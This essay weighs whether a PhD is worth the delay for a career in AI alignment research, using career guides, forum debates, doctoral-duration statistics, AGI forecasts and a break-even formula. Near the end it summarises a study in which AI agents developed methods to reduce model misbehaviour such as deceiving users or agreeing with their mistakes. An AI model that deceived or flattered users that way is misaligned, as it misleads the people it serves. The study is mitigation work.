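# Is a PhD worth it for AI alignment research?

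## The two routes into alignment research and how the dispute began

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems grow more capable. A misaligned system pursues aims its makers do not want it to have. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, attributes the worst risks of advanced AI largely to misalignment. Much of the work is empirical. Researchers test existing machine-learning models (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) for dangerous behaviour, study what happens inside them and try out safeguards. Other researchers prove theorems or reason about how systems that nobody has built yet would behave, but jobs in this theoretical work are scarcer.

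Safety organisations, meaning those that pay staff to work on AI safety, include AI companies with safety teams, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include non-profits such as METR, which assesses whether leading models could cause catastrophes, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. University groups at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cambridge do similar research, and their doctoral students do much of it. The field was tiny when people began to write career advice for it. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI.

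Someone finishing a first or second degree can enter alignment research by two routes. One is a PhD, usually in machine learning, followed by a research job. The other is direct entry, taking a job in a safety organisation without doing a PhD first. Some direct entrants prepare with a fellowship, a mentored research programme such as MATS that lasts weeks or months. People who have taken these routes disagree, sometimes sharply, about which a newcomer should choose.

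### What a PhD in machine learning involves

Getting into a PhD programme is hard, and grades matter less than publications and recommendation letters. Adam Gleave, drawing on his experience of admissions as a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020) that publications and letters largely decide an application, and that an applicant with no publications is extremely unlikely to enter a top-five programme. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith gave a rough bar for the top 20: one first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller meeting that runs alongside a conference), and a place as about third author on a paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Few undergraduates meet this bar by their final year, and some spend a year or two as research assistants to reach it, which adds to the time the PhD route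 takes.

How a PhD works depends on the country. American programmes commonly take students straight from a bachelor's degree. Applicants write a statement about their research interests rather than a fixed proposal, and the early years combine taught courses with research. In some programmes students choose a supervisor only after these initial studies, which, as *Should you do a PhD* points out, lets them get to know potential supervisors first. In Britain applicants normally approach a faculty member beforehand, agree on a topic and submit a proposal of two or three pages. In much of continental Europe students arrive with a master's degree, and the PhD can look much like a job. German universities, for instance, often employ doctoral students on fixed-term contracts, sometimes to work on a project for which a professor has already won a grant. Gleave says that a PhD takes at least three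 years in Britain and commonly up to six in the United States.

The supervisor matters a great deal wherever the student enrols. Supervisors are established researchers, usually professors, who comment on students' ideas, help shape their projects and later write recommendation letters for employers. Many labs informally apprentice new students, who work on the projects of older students or postdocs for a year or two before pursuing their own ideas. In AI research at leading American universities, supervisors customarily appear as co-authors on most or all of their students' papers, even when they contributed very little. Caspar Oesterheld, writing near the end of a computer science PhD, saw some sense in this custom because it gives supervisors a stake in their students' publishing.

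PhD students mainly produce papers, which they submit to peer-reviewed conferences, and the thesis often gathers several of them into one document. IIT Madras' *Why PhD is not a super sized masters* (2026) calls the thesis a by-product of learning a skill, which is to pick a problem, read the existing work critically and find what it has missed. The argument about alignment careers is also about this skill, specifically whether a PhD teaches it and what students give up to learn it there.

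### Research leads and research contributors

Whether the skill is worth those years depends on the job a person wants. The usual division of alignment jobs comes from *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Rogers-Smith copied most of the division into the 2022 guide, with credit, and many newcomers will have met it there.

A research lead proposes and runs research projects, and employers value leads mainly for choosing good projects. A research contributor mainly carries out projects that other people have proposed, and employers value contributors for doing this quickly and well. Contributors are often research engineers, who write and run the code for experiments. In empirical research, a lead needs strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning but only moderate programming skill, while a contributor needs to program very well but needs only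 moderate knowledge of alignment. Theoretical research also has leads, but it has very few contributor posts. In May 2022 the guide identified only one organisation that had any, the Alignment Research Center. A professor is a lead who also teaches and supervises students, and is the only kind of lead who must have a PhD.

Leads also need strong research taste, which a draft of Rogers-Smith's guide defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. An error in the code may waste a week, but a badly chosen question can waste a year of competent work.

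The dispute is mostly about leads because there is little disagreement about contributors. Nobody in the debate advises a good engineer who wants to remain an engineer to spend five years on a doctorate. Even Gleave, who has spent years recommending PhDs, called academia a poor place to learn research engineering because supervisors care about the direction of the research and a student's peers are "at best adequate engineers".

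Most leads, the people who choose and direct alignment projects, have PhDs. In 2022, DeepMind required a PhD for Research Scientists and not for Research Engineers, but the pattern also held at organisations with no such rule. A passage in the 2022 guide, mostly written by Shah, reports this pattern and attributes it to PhDs teaching research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. But it could also be that universities admit the people who would have become leads anyway, or that employers reward the title.

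Even in April 2022 there were exceptions. The writer (probably Shah, given how much of that passage Rogers-Smith copied) could name ten people who had no PhD, were doing the work of a lead and clearly deserved funding. But the writer also thought it plausible that several of them would do much better work five years later if they got the degree. Much of the debate consists of guesses like this one about how people would have done on a path they didn't take.

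The roles also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Leads have to carry out some of their own work, and contributors have to decide what to try when an experiment fails. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both groups the same title, Member of Technical Staff. Rogers-Smith thought the distinction was disappearing there, partly because those companies cared less about degrees and partly because their research relied more on engineering. Where contributors can gradually move into leading projects, direct entry offers a second route to the role that a PhD is supposed to prepare people for.

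### From default to dispute

The early guides generally favoured a PhD. Gleave encouraged most people interested in research to pursue one. If no top group made an offer the first time, he thought it was likely worth spending one or two years getting more research experience. (His guide is dated July 2020 but mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so he evidently revised it later.) He also wrote that a graduate could join a residency, a training post at an AI company, or start as an engineer and move gradually towards research. That might be faster than a PhD, but it would narrow the person's options because many organisations still required the degree. 80,000 Hours has called the PhD "practically the default" for future leads, but says most jobs do not need one.

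By 2022 some people disputed that a PhD should be the default route. Rogers-Smith kept it as the default for research leads but reported "pretty widespread disagreement about how good PhDs are". Rogers-Smith attributed most of the disagreement to differing views on how effectively a PhD trains the taste and skills that alignment research needs, and the rest to differing views on how soon to expect AGI, an AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. A student starting now will probably graduate too late to do anything useful if AGI is five years away, but the delay matters less if it is fifteen years away.

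Evidence about universities and their graduates could, at least in principle, settle the disagreement over how well a PhD trains people, but not the one over when AGI will arrive. Two people who agree entirely about the quality of a programme can still give a student opposite advice if they expect AGI at different times.

Readers responded to both points. In a June reply, *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, the forum user technicalities (2022) asked whether a PhD improves research taste at all. The user was in graduate school largely to improve their own taste, hoping to learn from hundreds of examples of good research decisions, but did not assume that this would work. The post also suggested that the link between PhDs and leadership at DeepMind and Google Brain was sometimes plain credentialism. On timelines, Alex Lawsen (2023) argued that *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much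 on timelines*. 80,000 Hours, where he worked as an adviser, came to a similar view, that how well a particular person suits a particular PhD probably matters more than when advanced AI arrives.

### The case for more PhDs and the case against

In March 2024 Gleave, Ortega and McGowan published the fullest defence of the PhD in this debate. Ortega and McGowan wrote the first draft from conversations with Gleave, and the opinions are mainly his. They argued that a PhD is usually the best way to become good at generating and evaluating research ideas, and so the best preparation for becoming a research lead. Gleave thought that leads were scarce and that too many people who wanted to become one were working alone or taking engineering jobs. Neither usually teaches the skill, because independent researchers tend to lack a mentor and engineers, though they have one, work on someone else's ideas.

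Gleave and colleagues recommend a PhD only in some cases. They say it is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety, and they advise anyone who wants to be a strong empirical contributor to join a good team as a research engineer. They expect training a research lead to take about five years, which makes it unattractive to someone who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive within that time. Such training is also much less useful if existing approaches to safety are more or less sufficient and only need to be carried out. They think an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. They accept most of the usual criticisms of PhDs but argue that the alternatives are usually worse.

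The opposing case appeared later on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people trade advice about careers in AI safety. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, argues that many students who hope to contribute to AI safety drift into PhDs without good reason, when a job or fellowship would teach them as much and put them closer to the people who could use their results. It also argues that people can become researchers without a PhD, because employers in machine learning want proof of good work. The post notes that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, who study the inner workings of models, have no graduate degrees.

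*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is also milder than its title. The author warns readers not to accept the advice without question, and is less confident that it applies outside Germany. The author grants that a PhD can still be the best path, especially for someone who cannot get a job at a safety organisation or a leading AI company. A PhD is necessary for becoming a professor and can lend credibility in governance work. The post also lists research taste among the good reasons to do one. Students have ideas, watch them fail and slowly get better at judging them, and the author doubts that anyone learns this from a boss who hands out the tasks.

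That concedes a good part of the argument for PhDs, just as the other side concedes most of the complaints against them. The two sides disagree about how often a PhD delivers the freedom to practise, and how good the alternatives are. Both rely largely on personal experience, but of different systems. Gleave had a great time in an American programme. The opposing post describes an unhappy time in a German one, and warns against German-style arrangements in which a professor hires a student for a fixed project and the student loses that freedom. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because the two sides are describing different kinds of PhD.

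Critics' complaints include unhappiness among students and a shortage of computing power in universities, but three others bear most directly on whether a PhD makes someone more useful to alignment. First, the degree takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and AI may change a great deal before the student graduates. Second, students often work alone and can wait months or years to learn whether a project succeeded. Third, academic careers depend on publications, citations and grants, and a paper can help a researcher get all three without making any AI system safer.

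## What years of study cost when the arrival of advanced AI is uncertain

How much the delay of a PhD matters depends on how long the degree takes, how much useful work the student does while enrolled, and how soon AGI arrives. Official statistics show fairly well how long the degree takes. The amount of useful work varies from student to student, and forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

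### How long a doctorate takes

The best figures on how long a PhD takes come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency that tries to survey everyone who earns a research doctorate in the country. For the year to June 2024, it listed 58,131 people from 459 institutions. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* reports that the 1,772 computer scientists among them took a median of 5.7 years from the start of their doctoral programme. Many had already spent time on a master's degree, so the median was 6.8 years from first entering graduate school and 8.0 from the bachelor's degree. Programmes are not getting much shorter. *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives 5.7 years for computer and information sciences in 2014, 5.8 in 2019 and 5.6 in 2024. None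 of these figures include students who left without the degree.

German doctorates are shorter, but students usually start them after a master's degree. *Sprint oder Marathon* (2021), a report by Germany's main research funder, the DFG, covers 2,710 doctorates completed in DFG-funded programmes in 2018. They took a median of 51 months. Only 18% of the students finished within three and a half years, and almost 27% needed more than five. The figures cover all subjects, and durations differ considerably between fields, so they are only a rough guide for computer science. The report also cites a 2012 survey by Jaksztat and colleagues, which found that doctoral students initially expect to finish about half a year sooner than they do.

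In Britain, a full-time PhD takes three or four years, according to *An essential guide to PhD study* from the graduate careers service Prospects, which adds that many students on three-year programmes finish the thesis in their fourth year. The University of Leeds' *Duration of study* sets a standard period of three years and a limit of four.

The wait before the course begins adds to these years. Most American computer science programmes close applications in December and start the following autumn. Someone who applies in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and finish in autumn 2032 if the PhD takes five years, or in spring 2033 if it takes the American median time. A British student who starts at the same time would finish in 2030 or 2031, and a German student who takes the DFG's median time would finish around the end of 2031.

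Applicants need not lose much by waiting. A final-year undergraduate can use the time to finish a degree, and someone with a job can keep working. But an applicant rejected by every programme has to wait another year, and places are getting scarcer. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that major American research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, the second large fall in a row. Their figure covers all subjects.

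### A six-year delay, priced with a Metaculus forecast

In a March 2023 post, Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, tried to estimate how much is lost by waiting. He warned that he had written it fairly quickly and was not speaking for the organisation. He took his probabilities from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, where a question about AGI then had a median date of July 2027.

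Such a median is the midpoint of a wide range of possible dates, though people often read it as a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year. Lawsen pointed out that the same forecasters gave 2027 itself only a 7% chance. They gave a 9% chance that AGI already existed by the question's criteria and a 25% chance that it would arrive before August 2024. They also put 41% on a date after January 2029, about six years from when he was writing, and 11% on no AGI before 2050.

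Excluding that last 9% leaves 91%, and 41/91 is 45%. So if AGI had not already arrived, there was a 45% chance that it would still not have arrived after a six-year delay. Lawsen treated this as the share of a career's value that survives the delay. A PhD would then have to make the later work about 2.2 times as valuable (1/0.45) to justify the delay.

The calculation treats the chance of graduating before AGI as the share of useful working years that remains. These are not quite the same, because someone who starts work at once also loses years if AGI comes early. If we join the probabilities Lawsen quoted with a smooth curve and count only years before 2050, someone who starts at once can expect about nine working years before AGI, and someone who waits six years can expect a little over five. The person who waits keeps about 57% of the working years, so their later work has to be only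 about 1.8 times as valuable to make up for the delay. The delay looks less harmful on this count because Metaculus users had put a fair amount of probability on dates decades away, and those scenarios contain many working years.

Lawsen did not believe the premises of his calculation. One is that work done after AGI arrives is worthless, which he thought very unlikely. Whether such work has value depends on what counts as AGI. A system could meet Metaculus's criteria while people still had years of safety work to do. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, commented under the post that the date to plan around is when the existential risk occurs, regardless of when someone says AGI has arrived. The calculation could also overvalue work done before AGI, if AI takes over much of alignment research before it meets anyone's definition of AGI.

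The sum also assumes that a PhD student contributes nothing until graduation. Lawsen called this "badly wrong". He compared a PhD to an entry-level research job, though he granted that the first year or two of an American programme can look much like more school. His examples were Alex Turner's thesis, on AI systems that seek power, and a paper by Collin Burns, then a second-year PhD student. These show that a student can produce useful research, but they are weak evidence of what a typical student produces. A student who works on alignment from the first year loses far less than one who writes a thesis on something else and hopes to switch later. A reader of Gleave and colleagues' defence of PhDs made the same distinction. Gleave and colleagues tell new students that it is fine to begin on other people's ideas and on projects unrelated to safety. This is sensible training, but it means that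 the early years may add little to alignment.

Finally, the calculation assumes that both routes lead to the same career, only with different starting dates. Someone who wants to be a professor but goes straight to work ends up in a different job, not in a professorship six years sooner, and that job may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AGI. Lawsen added that people who go straight to work also spend much of their first couple of years learning the basics, so the years they gain at the start are not their best ones.

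### The break-even multiplier

A short formula extends Lawsen's calculation to other forecasts and gives some credit for work done during the degree. It is an original illustration, not a published estimate, and its results are only as reliable as its inputs.

Suppose that advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year, as long as it has not arrived already. The half-life, H, is the number of years until the chance that it has arrived reaches 50%. D is the length of the PhD in years. From these comes s, the chance that the student graduates before AI arrives:

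s = 2^(−D/H)

When the yearly chance is constant, Lawsen's shortcut is exact, because s is also the share of a direct entrant's expected useful work that falls after the student graduates. The remaining 1 − s falls while the student is still enrolled.

The last input is f, the value of a year of the PhD relative to a year of direct work. It is 0 if the student does nothing useful before graduating and 0.5 if a year of the PhD is worth half a year in a job. Counting the direct entrant's expected work as 1, the student contributes f(1 − s) during the degree and m × s afterwards, where m is how many times more valuable the student's later work is than the direct entrant's. The two routes come out equal when these add up to 1, which gives the break-even multiplier:

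m = [1 − f(1 − s)] / s

For a five-year PhD the results are as follows.

| Half-life (H) | Chance of arrival each year | Chance of graduating first (s) | Break-even multiplier if f = 0 | Break-even multiplier if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 18% | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 13% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 7% | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 24 years | 3% | 87% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If the chance that advanced AI has not yet arrived halves every five years, a student has an even chance of finishing a five-year PhD before it arrives. For the PhD to match starting research immediately in expected value, the student's later work must be twice as good as that of someone who skipped the PhD if the PhD years produce nothing, or 50% better if those years are worth half as much as working years.

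The multiplier changes little when the half-life is long, but rises steeply as the half-life gets short. Cutting the half-life from 24 years to 10 raises the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.4, which a good programme might easily make up for. Cutting it from five years to two raises the multiplier from 2.0 to 5.7. The length of the programme also matters more when the half-life is short. With a half-life of two years, and counting no work done during the PhD, a four-year British PhD must make later work 4.0 times as valuable, and a 5.7-year American one must make it 7.2 times as valuable. With a half-life of 24 years, the two figures are 1.1 and 1.2.

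Useful work during the degree matters at every half-life, because raising f from 0 to 0.5 halves the improvement the student has to show afterwards. The early years matter most, since AI is least likely to have arrived by then. With a half-life of five years, someone who enters the field directly makes nearly as much of their expected lifetime contribution in the first two years as in the next three combined. A PhD student who spends the first two years on courses and unrelated projects, then does alignment work as useful as they would in a job, still needs a multiplier of about 1.5.

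The value of f also depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. Someone with an offer from a good safety team might reasonably put it well below 1. Someone whose only alternative is an unrelated software job might put it above 1, in which case the degree is worth doing even if it teaches them nothing. Students who enrol mainly to gain skills or credibility are at the low end, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* advises them to consider direct work instead.

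The formula counts every year of direct work as equally valuable, but people improve on the job. Lawsen argued that doing a PhD is more like skipping the most junior years of a career than delaying the whole career. If those junior years are worth half as much as later ones, the improvement the student needs also halves. But someone who went straight into direct work will have five years of experience by the time the student graduates, and the new graduate's work has to be better than theirs.

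The formula also ignores work done after AI arrives. If such work kept even a fifth of its value over a forty-year career, the multiplier for a half-life of five years and f = 0 would fall from 2.0 to about 1.4. The formula leaves out retirement too, but this makes little difference. Ending every career after forty years raises the multiplier for a half-life of 24 years from 1.16 to 1.24.

### What current forecasts imply

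Current forecasts would support almost any row of the table, partly because they are for different events. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters. To qualify, a single system must pass a fixed set of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The median for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, was October 2032. That system must pass harder tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it.

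The first date is about two years away, when a student who starts in autumn 2027 would be finishing their first year. The second is six years away, close to that student's graduation. If we treat these dates as half-lives and assume the PhD years produce nothing, the multipliers are about 6 and 1.8. Both medians are later than the July 2027 date that Lawsen quoted in 2023. People who turned down a PhD in 2023 because they expected AGI in 2027 would now be about three years into it, with two or three left, if they had enrolled that autumn.

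The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about a more demanding event. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The table's 24-year half-life matches the experts' date, but makes AGI seem slightly more imminent than they think because it leaves out the 20% chance that this agreement doesn't come before 2100. But the Institute wrote in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, that recent benchmark results suggest its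 median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also tracks how long a task an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace it would double about 14 times during a five-year PhD. This is a reason to doubt the formula's assumption that the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant, though it does not fix a date. If the chance peaks within the next few years, a student who enrols now would be doing the PhD during the years that matter most.

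A student needs to estimate when their own research will stop making a difference, and none of these events marks exactly that point. A student worried about systems that can automate AI research would want a date earlier than the Institute's, while one who expects years of safety work after AI passes Metaculus's tests would want one later than August 2028.

### "Within ten years" and "in ten years"

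Gleave and colleagues thought a PhD looked much better on a ten-year timeframe than on a five-year one, because it would leave about five years to contribute as a research lead. A reader objected that this holds if AI will arrive in about ten years, but not if it will arrive at some point within ten years, which could mean nine years or one. The reader concluded that people who expect AI within ten years should, depending on how the probability is spread over that period, start research as soon as possible.

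The objection about the wording is correct, and the difference is large. If AI arrives in exactly ten years, a student who contributes nothing during a five-year PhD loses half the available time, and must then do work twice as valuable to match someone who started research immediately. If AI is certain to arrive within ten years and every date is equally likely, the student can expect only a quarter of the other person's useful time, so the work must be four times as valuable. But the reader also suggested a half-life of ten years, which lowers the multiplier to 1.4, because there is then a 50% chance that AI takes longer than ten years, possibly much longer, and the graduate has time to make up the loss.

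Another reader answered that research does not have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD makes someone's research three times better but leaves half as much time to do it, the degree may well be worth it, because the total value is 1.5 times as high. A threefold gain would justify the degree if AI arrives in exactly ten years, or if the chance that it has not yet arrived halves every ten years. It would not justify the degree if AI is certain to arrive within ten years and could do so at any moment.

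The reader called a threefold gain plausible because research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few researchers or projects account for much of the value. This makes large differences between researchers believable but does not show that a PhD moves a given person from one level to another, and neither reader offered a measurement. Even the second reader thought that people motivated by existential risk generally should not do a PhD that contributes nothing directly to alignment.

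### Whether work now is worth more than work later

Todd raised a different objection, that Lawsen's calculation treats every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. He thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would probably still be growing by 10–20% a year or more when the danger arrived. An extra person adds more to a small field than to a large one. In community building, where newcomers go on to recruit others, Todd estimated that doing a year of work one year earlier makes it 10–20% more valuable. In research, he pointed out, some steps have to wait for others, so a hundred people working for one year will achieve far less than ten people working for ten years.

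Losses that large would change the table greatly. With a half-life of ten years and f = 0, the multiplier is 1.4 if a year of work is worth the same whenever it is done. If its value falls by a tenth for each year of delay, roughly the low end of Todd's range, the multiplier rises to about 2.4, and at the high end it is about 3.5. On these numbers, someone who thinks AI is probably more than a decade away could still have a strong reason to start work now.

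Todd's percentages were for community building, though, and he said that effects like these are hard to estimate. Lawsen agreed that the point belonged in the calculation but listed considerations that favor later work. People working shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like, and a research lead may become more useful as the field grows if most newcomers are juniors who need direction. Todd accepted that work can also gain value as AGI approaches. Lawsen's point about leads matters most for a PhD, because the case for the degree is mainly that it produces leads. That point holds only if the field keeps attracting more juniors than its existing leads can supervise.

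Todd also argued that people should plan as if AI were coming sooner than they expect, because the community can have more impact if it comes soon. In his example, someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in less than ten years, after a medium span or after a long one might want about 70% of people's effort to go to the shortest case.

This matters a lot for someone who has no idea which forecast to trust. Suppose they give equal odds to a half-life of two years and one of 24, and that the PhD years again produce nothing. If every working year before AI counts equally, the multiplier is only about 1.2, because nearly all of those years belong to the slow scenario. If the two scenarios count equally, however many years each contains, it is about 1.9. If the fast scenario gets 70% of the weight, in the spirit of Todd's example, it is 2.6. So Lawsen's advice to spread one's probabilities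 widely does not settle whether to enrol. The person still has to decide whether a year of work is worth more in the scenario with fewer working years, and Todd argues reasonably that it is.

### Should shorter timelines mean fewer PhDs?

Tristan Cook, another commenter, agreed with Lawsen that personal fit is important and that students should not plan around a median date or defer entirely to Metaculus. But he did not think this showed that the choice depends little on timelines, as the post's title claimed. Forecasts of AGI's arrival had moved earlier over the previous few years, so he found it very plausible that the ideal number of people doing PhDs had fallen. In other words, he suggested, the bar for personal fit should go up. Cook himself expected AGI relatively soon and worried that the post would nudge more people into PhDs.

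Lawsen replied that timelines do not change the value of the options very much, whereas personal fit can change the value of a PhD enormously. He also doubted that it makes sense to decide what fraction of a community should be in each job and allocate people accordingly. Cook's objection does not depend on such an allocation, because each applicant can apply a higher bar to their own case.

Cook is right that the size of the effect depends on a person's timelines, and the table shows roughly where it becomes important. Todd, who sided with Lawsen on much else, thought that moving a median from 25 years to 20 would hardly affect the choice, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could affect it a lot. The formula supports this view. If those medians are treated as half-lives, moving from 25 years to 20 raises the multiplier from 1.15 to 1.19, and a well-matched supervisor could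 easily be worth more than that. At a half-life of two years, even a student whose PhD years are half as useful as years in a job must do work 3.3 times as valuable afterwards. Some people may manage that, but far fewer than could manage 1.2 times.

Lawsen listed some reasons for caution that make a PhD look even less worthwhile if AGI comes soon. In that case, AGI will probably come from scaling up something like today's leading systems, which are harder to study in a university than in a company. Some students may also be unable to work on alignment during their PhD. He noted that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which helps if timelines shorten during the degree, but not if they shorten because AGI has arrived. Because many jobs do not require a PhD, he thought it looked like a mistake to start one before checking whether direct entry was possible.

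## Whether research training keeps its value as AI does more of the research

Whether a PhD improves someone's later work enough to justify the delay depends partly on how useful the student's skills still are at graduation. Even someone who expects AGI in 2050, and so has plenty of time to finish a PhD, could spend much of it learning to do things that AI will do more cheaply by 2032.

Suppose a PhD would make someone's later work twice as valuable as direct entry would, with half of the gain coming from carrying out research better and half from choosing better questions. If the value of a year's work halves every five years, that gain just makes up for the delay of a five-year PhD. If AI takes over carrying out the research, the later work is only 1.5 times as valuable, and the PhD no longer makes up for the delay unless the PhD years are about half as useful as working years. But good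 questions may become more valuable when AI can pursue them quickly, so the gain could also grow.

The skills of people who skip the PhD can lose value too, and research engineers' skills may lose value first. But someone in a job uses each skill soon after learning it. A student who spends years preparing for later work has more to lose if that work changes in the meantime.

### The two-year project and the next model

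Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025) described this worry vividly to students in *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk that MIT published that August. He is a research scientist at Anthropic and helped invent diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. He repeated the talk in April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and in June at Stanford.

He said that the amount of science anyone can do with little effort, by asking an AI model, keeps rising. Someone may work extremely hard for two years and make a big advance, only to end up roughly where anyone could then get by asking a model. They could have waited two years and done the same project in three days. He suggested that researchers stay ahead by doing targeted projects in relatively large collaborations, which move faster. He thought this discouraged open-ended exploration, a conclusion he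 called "horrifying" but probably true. That is awkward for defenders of the PhD, who value it largely because students can explore their own ideas.

His evidence was how quickly models had been passing tests, including METR's measurements of how long a task they can complete. In the 2025 talk, he extrapolated that in early 2027 a model would have an even chance of completing a full day's work. *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026), an account of the Stanford talk by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, reports that the task length had grown about tenfold by June, exceeding his expectation.

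A conversation with a graduate student prompted Sohl-Dickstein's talk. The student expected AGI in about three years but planned to finish a PhD in another couple of years, take a postdoc and then look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student believed the forecast in casual conversation but planned a career around a different one. He did not know what an academic's job would look like in a decade or two. Because he thought no career was safe from the coming disruption, he advised people to pursue what they most wanted instead of giving up ambition for security.

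He did not say outright whether anyone should do a PhD, and DeepTech reports that he didn't in the Stanford version either. His charge of inconsistency applies only to people who share the student's forecast, so it gives someone who expects AGI in thirty years no reason to change plans.

The warning about two-year projects also doesn't apply equally to every PhD. A student who finishes a paper every six or nine months is much less exposed than one who works on a single problem until graduation, and an employee at a safety organisation can make the same mistake of committing to one long project. Sohl-Dickstein advised asking whether a project will matter when it is finished, not whether it would matter today. He thought that foundational datasets, experiments that are hard to repeat and work that sets the questions for later researchers would hold their value. He was wary of methods that a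 larger model would make unnecessary, and gave the example of researchers who spent their careers designing features by hand for image classifiers before larger models trained on more data made that work irrelevant.

Another part of the talk weakens the case for training more. He told the audience to imagine that AI will be able to do anything they can do at a computer or in a paper notebook. Before AI reached that point, he expected a period when the best few percent of people in a field would be in enormous demand, because AI would multiply what they could do. After that period, demand would drop to almost nothing. On this view, a PhD can be very worthwhile if the student reaches the top few percent and graduates before the period ends.

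### Replies from defenders of the PhD

Phillip Isola, who runs a lab at MIT, thinks this is one of the most exciting times to start a PhD in AI. His *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) contains ten short replies to questions from anxious students.

Some students ask how to begin a five-year PhD when the world may change so much. Isola answers that a PhD student's job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, so if the frontier moves, the student can move with it. This answers the warning about two-year projects, because a PhD commits the student to a supervisor and a university for years, but usually not to one question. How freely the student can change direction depends on the programme. A German student whose professor hired them for a fixed project may have to continue with a problem that a new model has made easy. Employees can change direction too, and those at AI companies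 may learn sooner what the next model can do. So Isola's reply doesn't show that a PhD is better than a job, only that it need not become obsolete halfway through.

Isola has a partial answer for students who fear that an AI will do this year's work better next year. He says next year's AI might depend on their work, because models build on methods and insights that people publish. That is true of some research, but not of a method that the next model would have made unnecessary anyway, and students still have to work out which kind of project they have. Isola also points out that work has value in the present. Even if AI will eventually cure cancer, better diagnosis saves lives until then, and the cure may take ten times as long as people expect. He credits Sohl-Dickstein with a similar argument for research that brings benefits soon.

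Isola is less convincing on whether anyone will need the expertise. He argues that becoming an expert will take nearly as many hours as it used to, because the human brain limits how fast people learn. If so, experts will remain scarce, and people who trained early will have a lead that others cannot quickly close. But scarce expertise is valuable only if there is still a use for it, and on that point Isola mostly states his beliefs. He thinks humans will keep a role in research and that people will want humans in the loop who understand each part of it. He also encourages students by telling them that their skills will transfer to other work and that love of research can be reason enough for a PhD. The second point may be true, but it doesn't help someone who is choosing a route by its effect on AI risk.

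People hope to manage the risks of AI by keeping humans in charge of important decisions. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Jonathan Chu, Times Higher Education, 2026) argues that if nobody trains as an expert any more, those humans will fall behind the research frontier and be unable to spot the AI's mistakes, even though they formally have the power to correct them. This explains why a society would want experts. Chu also predicts that policymakers and companies will value experts highly, but that doesn't follow, because institutions often fail to pay for things they need. Nor does it follow that the experts must have PhDs, since a researcher at a safety organisation may keep up with the frontier just as well.

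### What AI agents can and cannot do in research

Two studies from 2026 tested how much research AI agents can already do, and got very different results. Both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of model misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes, each measured by benchmarks. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and measured how each one scored on a small model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the agents' best methods reduced the misbehaviour, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

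For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten problems. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the people received $150.

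The contest was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 and so partly luck. Leading researchers at AI companies might also have produced better ideas. (Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the agents' underlying model.)

In another comparison, the researchers started 30 new runs with one of the human ideas and told the agents to try it faithfully before improving on it or moving to something else. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so a starting suggestion from a person with research experience had no measurable benefit. Many PhD students in machine learning spend much of their time looking for a method that improves a known score, and the result suggests that this skill may soon lose its value.

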